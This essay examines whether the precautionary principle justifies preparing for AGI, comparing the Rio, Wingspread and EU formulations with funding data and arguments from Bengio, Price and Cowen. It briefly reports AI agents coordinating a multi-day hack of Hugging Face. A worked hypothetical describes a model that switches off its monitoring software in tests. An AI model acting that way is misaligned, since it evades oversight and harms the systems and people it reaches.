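# The Precautionary Principle and Preparation for Artificial General Intelligence

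## AGI, preparation for it, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before anyone has proved that the harm will come. It comes from environmental and health policy, where regulators often waited for proof that a substance, such as asbestos, was dangerous and got it too late. "Better safe than sorry" is the usual summary, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, though the formal versions differ considerably in what they require. Some writers now apply the principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work. Supporters of precaution think society should prepare anyway, while critics doubt that people can prepare usefully for something they know so little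 about.

People who think dangerous AGI is very unlikely within the next decade are often asked whether we should spend money on safety anyway, just in case. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, an essay by one such sceptic, supports spending probably no more than "low millions" of dollars to begin with, and only on finding out whether the danger is real. A forum reader responding to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good, agreed that effective altruists overestimate how close AGI is but still thought a 10 percent chance "more than enough to justify EA efforts here". Both sides accept some precaution but disagree about how much spending it justifies, and on what.

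### What counts as AGI

Most people who use the term "AGI" mean AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. This definition is loose, since AI that can do most of that work may arrive many years before AI that can do all of it. Some writers apply the term only to systems that can act on their own, or only to those that outdo human experts. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, instead uses "transformative AI" in its announcement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. People usually define that term by the AI's effects on society rather than by a list of abilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that Will MacAskill co-wrote, focuses on AI that can speed up research. Such a system could, the paper argues, bring a century of technological progress in a few years, though it might still be bad at many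 ordinary jobs.

The choice of definition matters for precaution because someone can consistently believe that AGI in the strictest sense is decades away and that AI will be dangerous next year. No single ability settles whether AGI is close. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that a computer's inability to play chess would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but the competent play of IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 turned out to be weak evidence for it.

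AI has advanced a lot since then. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, proposing research directions and solving open-ended problems, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have also done harm. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

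### Five kinds of preparation

Preparation work means research, testing, institutions and rules intended to reduce the dangers of AGI before it exists or becomes dangerous. It comes in five main kinds.

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has approved, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to do rigorous alignment research on a larger scale.

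A second kind is testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens. Developers do some of this testing themselves and leave some to outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it runs a broad set of tests and works with a range of external testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades for safety as a whole.

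Preparation also involves rules and institutions. The Future of Life Institute counts the European Union as a leader in regulating AI safety, and companies have made their own proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in an essay of November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five of them. The first three would require risk assessments, introduce testing and auditing, and place evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. The other two would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and slow the most advanced development generally.

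General resilience means making society harder to harm, whatever the source of the threat. It includes stronger cyber defence and protection against pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, works on both, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of AI safety funders. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026, compared with $30 million in all of 2024.

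Finally, developers or governments can slow or pause AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He regards a full stop or pause, however, as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, and thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

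These kinds of work differ greatly in cost and in how much a person has to believe about AGI to justify funding them. Resilience requires the least belief, because defences against hackers and engineered viruses are worthwhile against human attackers even if AGI never comes. Testing requires only slightly more, because testers can work on existing models without a theory of AGI, though good results today don't show that a very different future system will be safe. Alignment research assumes that what researchers learn now will carry over to AGI, which is a larger assumption and the main objection critics raise. Rules vary in both respects. A duty to assess risks takes up some of a company's staff time, while a limit on the speed of development gives up whatever benefits faster development would have brought.

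Of the possible preparations, a long pause would sacrifice the most, because medicines, income and other benefits would arrive late or never. Anyone who supports a pause has to believe that the danger is large, that it is near enough for delay to matter, and that other developers will not carry on. A person can reject a pause and still want better cyber defences, so a general argument for "preparing" shows little unless it is tied to specific measures.

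### What people spend

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives figures for eleven funders, which total roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and starts from a much lower total of $220 million for 2025. In its model, annual funding reaches only $410 million in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the amount Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026, unless a good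 part of that money falls outside the strict definition.

These totals leave out spending by governments and the AI companies themselves. There is only rough evidence of what the companies spend. In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated from staffing that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic has since begun moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, so the column may already understate the share Anthropic spends on safety.

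Spending on AI development is of another order. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the plans of five companies for capital projects in 2026 and gets as much as $828 billion:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
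| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion |

That is about 460 times the expected safety giving for the year. The comparison is crude, since these companies also build things that have little to do with AGI, and capital spending leaves out most salaries. Looking at a single developer gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), which is more than five times what the eleven funders together expect to give in the whole year. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, or about 18 times that year's safety giving according to the bulletin's figures. This comparison is still imperfect because part of Anthropic's money pays for safety research.

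The sceptic's "low millions" would mean cutting the present safety budget by a factor of several hundred. That budget is tiny compared with the cost of development, but whether it is too small depends on what safety work can achieve, which the spending figures don't measure.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

People call the future of AI "uncertain" in several senses, and arguments about precaution often switch between them. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. People face risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A roulette player faces risk, for example, because each number on a wheel with 37 pockets has a one in 37 chance of coming up.

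Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but cannot put meaningful probabilities on it. Someone choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage is in this position, because interest rates may rise or fall over twenty years and nobody can calculate the odds. John Maynard Keynes, who made a similar distinction, included the interest rate twenty years ahead and the prospect of a European war among his examples. "We simply do not know," he wrote. In intermediate cases, a person can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10 to 20 percent. The narrower the range, the closer the case is to risk.

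Under ignorance, people also do not know all the possible outcomes. For example, a homeowner who finds an unlabelled drum of liquid in the shed does not know what the liquid might do, let alone how likely each effect is.

Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this definition. A lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate would save it, others that it will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The treatment would also harm land animals that drink the water. The scientists disagree about how the lake works, and if the people living nearby disagree about how much the animals matter, they will also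 disagree about what a good outcome is.

These differences determine which methods are available. With risk, one can calculate the expected value of a choice by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Without probabilities this is impossible, and philosophers disagree about what should replace it. Precautionary principles are one proposal. Some theorists argue that no replacement is needed, since a person can always state a probability as a measure of their own confidence. The social theorist Jon Elster replied that a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would act on the number. Keynes observed that people who have to decide mostly behave as if they had done the calculation anyway.

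Only a small part of the AGI question is a matter of risk. One example is how often a given model breaks its instructions in a given test, which testers can measure by running the test a thousand times and counting. The count is no longer a reliable guide once the model or the setting changes.

The date of AGI's arrival is a matter of uncertainty. The possible answers are easy to list (this decade, the next, later, never), but there are no past arrivals to count, so forecasts rest on judgement. These judgements are hard to turn into probabilities. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. One reader took "unlikely" to leave a chance of more than 10 percent, and another replied that people vary a lot in the percentages they attach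 to such words. Anyone who argues that a 10 percent chance justifies the spending is treating this uncertainty as if it were risk, and much of the later argument depends on whether that is legitimate.

Estimates of the harm are even less precise. According to *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, people in the AGI safety community put the chance of AGI killing all or most of humanity between 5 and 95 percent. This is a critic's description, and the spread may reflect disagreement between people more than any one person's uncertainty. Taken as a single range, though, it is barely more informative than having no probability.

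How AGI would work is a case of deep uncertainty. Researchers disagree about which technology would produce it and whether its goals would resemble human ones. People who take the danger equally seriously can therefore want very different remedies. Amodei believes the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers and societies make. Lifland agrees that choices matter but does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people. People also disagree about values, such as how many years of medical progress they would give up for a somewhat smaller chance of extinction.

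Ignorance covers the possibilities nobody has thought of. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration, but the list may be incomplete. General resilience is most appealing here because some resilience measures will help against threats nobody foresaw.

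## The standard formulations of the precautionary principle

Whether the precautionary principle supports any of these preparations depends on the version used. Diplomats, activists, officials and philosophers have written many versions since the 1970s. They differ in how great the threatened harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what response they then require.

### From German forests to Brussels

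The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. German lawmakers applied the idea in the 1970s, when forests were dying and the seas were becoming more polluted. They banned certain substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive.

According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the principle first gained international recognition in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). The Charter is stricter than most later texts, although it does not contain the phrase "precautionary principle". It requires anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the possible harm is not fully understood, the activity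 "should not proceed".

Germany then took its idea to the countries around the North Sea. At a conference in 1987, their ministers accepted that they might have to restrict "the most dangerous substances" before anyone had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act against some substances even with no scientific evidence that emissions were causing the effects. They still needed evidence about the substances themselves, because the promise covered only those that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, which are properties scientists can test for.

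The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments agreed that where there was a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They would apply this approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor country has less to do than a rich one. Two treaties of the same year have similar wording. The climate convention keeps the condition that measures be cost-effective, but the biodiversity convention omits it and lowers the threshold for harm from serious or irreversible damage to a "significant reduction or loss" of biological diversity.

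The governments at Rio used the term precautionary "approach". American negotiators have opposed the word "principle" in international declarations because courts can enforce a principle of law. The precautionary principle has this legal status in the European Union.

A rival version came from a private meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove harm afterwards. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to human health or the environment, even if the causal link is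 not fully established. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires the decision to be open and democratic, include the people it may affect, and consider every alternative, "including no action".

The EU's treaty made the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy without defining it. Ministers were asking for guidelines, and the European Commission worried that governments would use precaution as cover for protectionism. Its communication of 2000 is therefore closer to a procedure than a definition. Officials first identify a possible harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate the data as completely as they can and report what remains uncertain. If they are too uncertain to determine the risk, politicians decide whether to act, and the Commission accepts that doing nothing may be the right response. Any measure must be proportionate to the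 chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and fit with measures already in force elsewhere. The politicians must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new evidence comes in.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on his analysis. The harm condition, which Manson calls the damage condition, specifies the kind of threatened harm to which the principle applies. The knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what should happen when a case meets both conditions. Changing any of these parts produces a new version of the principle.

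The bioethicist David Resnik did this deliberately, because he wanted a principle for cases in which people lack the evidence to calculate probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version requires "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious". The table lists its components alongside those of the official and semi-official texts.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
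|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Significant risk to nature | People do not fully understand the possible harm | The activity should not proceed |
| North Sea ministers, 1987 | Possible damage to the North Sea from the most dangerous substances | No absolutely clear evidence of a causal link | Controls on the substances, where necessary |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Lack of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, which states may not postpone because of the uncertainty |
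| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Gaps in the evidence about cause and effect | Precautionary measures of some kind, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects on health or the environment beyond the level society has chosen to accept | Scientific grounds for concern, but too little data to determine the risk | Anything from a research programme to a ban, in proportion, or no measure at all |
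| Resnik, 2003 | Serious threat, judged by its size and by whether people could reverse it | Scientific arguments make the threat plausible | Reasonable measures to prevent or reduce it |

The harm conditions all come from environmental and health policy, so applying the principle to AGI extends it. The extension is easy for human extinction, which threatens human health on any reading. It is harder for AI-enabled autocracy, which could leave both health and the environment intact. A wide reading has precedent, though. The Wingspread participants wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", and *Precautionary Principle (version 2)* (Munthe, 2020) lists artificial intelligence among the technologies to which ethicists have applied the principle.

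A low bar for harm also causes problems. Turner and Hartzell ask whether a person who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden is threatening the environment. They also point out that concern for health and concern for the environment can conflict. Genetically modified crops might feed hungry people now and damage ecosystems later, and the Wingspread statement does not rank health and the environment. How much evidence the knowledge condition should require is also much disputed, and the texts specify it only with terms such as "plausible" and "reasonable grounds".

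The remedies vary most. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four meanings of "precautionary measure": abstaining from the risky activity, making the harm less likely, limiting how much harm the activity does, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. An AI developer could decline to train a model, could test it and correct its faults, or could restrict what it can reach once it is running. A government could also make developers pay into a compensation fund. Supporters of precaution can cite Wingspread whether they want the first of these measures or the last.

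Rio and Resnik narrow the choice by attaching conditions to the remedy. The Rio Declaration protects only cost-effective measures. Resnik says a reasonable measure should be effective, proportionate to the threat, realistic, cost-effective and consistent with how people treat similar threats, although Resnik regards the list as neither complete nor compulsory. Under both versions, therefore, it matters whether the measure would work. If someone opposes funding alignment research, the Rio wording rules out the objection that nobody has proved AGI is dangerous, but it allows the objection that nobody has shown the research would help.

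A fair demand for evidence that a remedy works lies somewhere between no evidence and proof, but none of the standard texts specifies where. Evidence about a remedy is often missing for the same reason as evidence about the threat. Turner and Hartzell tried repairing the Wingspread statement by requiring whoever runs the risk to take the measures they judge most effective, but then asked how anyone could identify those measures without understanding what causes the harm. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, prefers the cheaper of two measures that a consistent version of the principle can recommend, but warns against comparing costs in a way that makes scientific uncertainty a ground for "continual delay".

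The European Commission counts funding a research programme as itself a precautionary measure, and it expects research to continue for as long as a measure is in force. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, a government may restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. In both cases the research is mainly meant to find out how large the risk is. That fits the AGI sceptic's proposal to spend a little on learning whether the danger is real. It gives less direct support to a large programme that assumes the danger is real and tries to address it.

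### Weak and strong versions

In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. In its strong form, a serious but uncertain threat gives people a reason, or even a duty, to act. Munthe also calls these forms "argumentative" and "prescriptive", which are more informative terms because the weak form restricts the arguments people may use and the strong form prescribes conduct. The Rio Declaration is the standard example of the weak form, and the Wingspread Statement is the standard example of the strong form.

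Turner and Hartzell observe that people who take no precautions fully comply with the weak form, as worded in the Rio Declaration, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. Suppose a government refuses to restrict a pesticide because scientists have not proved that it kills bees. If the threat is serious and the restriction is cost-effective, the refusal conflicts with the Rio wording. If the government refuses because farmers would lose too much income, it complies, because it has not relied on uncertainty.

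Critics use the gap between the weak and strong forms of the principle to make what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak form is true but trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form is incoherent, because precautions can be dangerous too.

People have insisted on certainty more often than the first half of the objection suggests. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up an ostensibly independent group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, to cast doubt on the evidence that passive smoking is harmful. The group argued, among other things, that nobody should act against a possible danger until they have full scientific proof of it. The weak principle directly answers that argument, so it is useful in debates where people argue this way.

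The disagreement about AGI is mostly over how much to spend, not whether to wait for proof. The sceptic who would spend "low millions" on finding out whether AGI is dangerous can accept the weak principle, and so can the people who would spend billions, but this brings them no closer to agreeing on a budget. To show that society *must* prepare, supporters of precaution need a stronger principle, and they have to defend what it adds.

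"Strong" is also ambiguous, so two people who both reject "the strong principle" may be rejecting different things. A version can be strong because small harms trigger it, because weak evidence triggers it, because its remedy is drastic, or because it makes the remedy compulsory. The philosopher Per Sandin, who also analysed the principle, treats compulsion as a separate element alongside harm, knowledge and remedy.

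### The burden of proof

In *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, MacLeod compares nine formulations and argues that some writers are wrong to treat a reversed burden of proof as the most extreme form of strong precaution. A restriction acts directly on a dangerous activity, while a rule about who must supply the evidence acts indirectly and may never lead to a restriction. For example, a regulator that gathers all the evidence about a chemical and then bans it imposes a severe remedy under the ordinary burden of proof. If it instead lets a company sell the chemical after filing a short safety report, the remedy is mild even though the burden is reversed.

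The burden of proof can be light or heavy. One of MacLeod's nine formulations requires the advocates of an activity to prove that its risks "aren't unreasonable", and another requires them to show that it will cause no harm at all. Critics often attack the heavier requirement, arguing that nobody can prove absolute safety and so all progress would stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because proponents are usually expected to prove safety only up to some threshold. But the Science and Environmental Health Network, an advocate of the principle, did write that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness".

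In practice, regulators reverse the burden of proof for some products but not others. In the EU, companies must supply evidence of safety before they can sell medicines, pesticides or food additives. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex. The European Commission allows officials to move the burden to producers in particular cases but refuses to make this a general rule.

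Who bears the burden of proof affects how much anyone learns about a risk. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but may prefer not to if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden, so that people who want to restrict an activity produce at least some evidence of serious harm, and the activity's proponents supply information about it before they get approval.

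### A rule for acting, believing or deciding

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of rule the precautionary principle is. Most people treat it as a rule for choosing what to do. Examples include Resnik's version and attempts to base the principle on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sandin proposed the less formal rule of doing what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. This is attractive because people can often agree on what a cautious person would do, but nearly everything they disagree about is part of "the circumstances".

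On a second reading, the principle concerns what to believe, or at least what to assume. Someone testing a chemical can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Scientists normally guard more carefully against false alarms, because a false claim, once accepted, misleads later research. A regulator might reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Toxicologists routinely build in such caution by taking a dose that appears acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to get a dose they will treat as acceptable for people. The number is a safety margin to use until they know more, not an estimate of how much more sensitive people are than animals.

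John Harris and Søren Holm object to giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety, because a person who does this consistently will end up with a distorted picture of the world and make worse decisions. The European Commission avoids this problem by separating scientists' caution in assessing data from the precautionary principle, which it reserves for the people who decide what to do about the risk. On that view, a forecaster who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe should report 2 percent, and a government should apply the precautionary principle when it decides whether that risk is too high.

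The third reading treats the principle as a requirement on how people make decisions. Joel Tickner, who took part in the Wingspread meeting, developed a six-step procedure. Officials define the problem, identify who should take part, and settle who is responsible for what. They then study the possible effects on health and the environment and compare the alternatives before choosing precautions, which they revisit as they learn more. In another procedural version, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, the decision-maker first rules out every act that has any chance of an outcome worse than a fixed threshold, then chooses among the rest by another method.

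A procedure can suit many different problems, but Sandin worries that it soon mixes with so many other legal and moral rules that nobody can recognise it as a precautionary principle. Steel tries to keep the readings together by treating the ban on using uncertainty as an excuse as a "meta" principle, which rules out any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. People then specify the harm, the evidence and the precaution for each case, and keep the precaution in proportion to the threat.

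### Hansson's defence of the official texts

Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher behind the dying-lake example, thinks critics have attacked a principle that governments never adopted. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained in 2001 that under the precautionary principle "you are not allowed to balance costs against benefits". Yet the Rio Declaration applies only to cost-effective measures, and the European Commission requires officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. Other critics say the principle ignores science or forces people to act on every remote possibility, but the Commission's procedure begins with a scientific evaluation and warns against aiming for zero risk.

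Hansson reads the official principle as a limited rule about evidence. Ordinarily, scientists accept a claim only after it has passed strict tests, and policymakers rely on the claims scientists have accepted. The principle also lets policymakers act directly on suggestive data. In Hansson's hypothetical example, pigs develop liver cancer after eating feed that contains nanoparticles also found in some baby creams. Toxicologists find no sign that the particles pass through skin, but they have data only for healthy skin, and babies get rashes and infections. This evidence would not justify a scientist in announcing that the creams cause cancer, but a regulator could reasonably take them off the shelves until someone has done the tests.

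Policymakers who take the second route must use the same kinds of evidence as scientists and judge its strength in the same way. They may differ only in how much evidence they need before acting. Hansson considers this ordinary good sense, since generals do not wait for proof of an attack and engineers close a lift on weak signs of cable damage. People regularly dispute it only in health and environmental policy, where precautions threaten powerful interests, which is why it needed a name only there.

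This is a convincing reading of Rio and of the Commission's communication. It is harder to reconcile with the World Charter for Nature, another official text, under which people should stop activities whose harmful effects they don't fully understand. Hansson's history of the official principle starts with the North Sea declaration of 1987 and so omits the Charter. Hansson also sets aside the stronger rules that environmental groups favour, including those like Wingspread's, because they have no legal force, but critics of those rules may still be right about them.

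Mild wording can also have strong effects once it is part of a legal system. In 2018 the EU's General Court held that the principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones. The court upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and some of the restrictions would have had no legal basis without the principle.

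Governments also do not always follow their own texts. European law on genetically modified organisms still rests on the uncertainties of the 1970s, although scientists have since carried out millions of experiments without the harm they originally feared. Hansson blames this on a failure to apply the principle, because the Commission's guidelines require regular review. That is a fair reading of the guidelines, but a company bound by an outdated rule has little reason to care whether the principle or its neglect is at fault. Precautionary rules for AI are likely to be just as hard to loosen later.

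### One AI proposal under Rio and Wingspread

Suppose a company wants to let a new AI model do internal research with very little human supervision. In tests, the model has occasionally switched off the software that monitors it. Nobody knows whether it would do so in real work or what would follow if it did. A regulator is considering whether to require three months of outside testing first.

If the Rio Declaration is extended from the environment to people, the regulator first asks whether the possible damage is serious or irreversible. If it is, the regulator may not drop the testing requirement merely because the danger is unproven. It may drop the requirement because three months of delay would cost more than the tests are likely to be worth, or because it has no staff to interpret the results. The text addresses states, so the company itself has no duty under it.

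The Wingspread statement has a lower threshold, since any threat of harm to human health is enough. Someone must then take precautions, although these need not be the three months of tests. The company has to make the case that its plan is safe. The regulator has to involve the people the plan might affect, which for a powerful AI system could mean almost everyone. It must also consider alternatives, such as keeping the model under close supervision or not using it for research.

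The two versions differ most if the tests take place and the results are inconclusive. Under Rio, the regulator can let the company go ahead once the regulator has no further cost-effective measure to impose, whereas under Wingspread the presumption is against the plan until the company meets its burden of proof, which inconclusive results do not do. Funding for alignment research would have to be worth its cost under Rio. Under Wingspread, it would be one possible precaution, and it would help the company meet its burden only if the research produced evidence about this particular model.

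## The case that precaution justifies preparing for AGI

People who want society to prepare for AGI often argue that nobody has shown it will be safe, and that the possible harm is too great to accept until somebody does. Some want more research and regulation and others want to ban the most powerful systems, but the argument does not support both proposals equally well.

### From uncertainty to precaution

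The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, starts from a claim he considers indisputable, that companies are racing towards AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and nobody knows how to make such systems behave as their developers intend. No sceptic can describe a method that reliably controls even present systems, though sceptics give many reasons for not worrying, for example that AI only predicts the next word, or that companies will want their products to be safe. Because the possible harm includes human extinction, Bengio thinks people need very strong evidence before they conclude that all is well, and he finds that the sceptics' arguments fall far short. In his view, rational people in this position would admit their uncertainty and follow decision theory, "which leads to the precautionary principle".

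Bengio also argues that governments may start preparing too late if they wait until AGI is obviously close. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to put in place. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought its abilities were decades away.

Bengio proposes a massive effort in safety research, together with regulation and treaties. Countries and companies can't coordinate perfectly enough to avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrollable AGI, so somebody has to work out how to control AGI. Bengio accepts that caution may delay large benefits but would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than gamble with everyone's life.

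The step from decision theory to the precautionary principle needs more support than Bengio gives it. Under standard decision theory, people should maximise expected value, and anyone who can do that needs no separate principle. Many of Bengio's replies weigh gains against losses in this way. In them, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5 percent chance on extinction-level harm, though he does not think such numbers are enough to settle policy. The burden of proof is the more distinctively precautionary part of his argument. As in the Wingspread statement, the people who want to go ahead must show that doing so is safe.

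The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends this uneven burden. The title is a slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors already work this way, examining many people who turn out to be healthy because missing one heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts lean the other way because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some leading AI researchers were worried, and *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be nearly certain that they were wrong.

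Price compares the safety of spaceflight and commercial aviation to show how low the risk from AI should be. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

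The comparison is loose because airlines can count accidents over millions of flights, and there is no comparable record for AGI. A low threshold for acting also doesn't settle how large the response should be. One sceptic in the effective altruism movement guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million, which is exactly Price's limit. The sceptic supports some investigation and some precautions but does not consider them urgent.

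Another member of the movement, a philosopher, has put forward a deliberately minimal argument for worrying about AI:

1. People will build superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
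4. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control of their future. Such a risk calls for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions.

The 1 percent is only the chance that the technology arrives. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the technology would put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent, which is still 10,000 times Price's limit.

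An AI researcher rejected this argument's second premise. The researcher said that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 percent unless there is good evidence to the contrary, and that progress in language models is poor evidence because they lack abilities AGI would need. The philosopher answered that this decade is not typical, because progress has been surprising and some experts are worried. Another participant started from a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5 percent per decade, and divided that by five to be cautious. The participant still thought the resulting 0.5 percent was worth worrying about. All these figures are guesses, but much lower ones are hard to justify without near certainty that present methods will not lead to AGI.

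The minimal argument is meant for people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all, and it is effective against them. It leaves open which precautions to take, so even the "low millions" sceptic could accept all four premises.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Others find the same uncertainty reassuring. In an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of a radically new technology. People had little idea at the start what printing or fossil fuels would bring, he says, and it was still right to go ahead. He thinks people who argue about the distant future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than the complicated ways in which things might turn out well. He calls extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine, and concludes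 that "we should take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls it a fallacy to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would find it comforting not to know what to expect.

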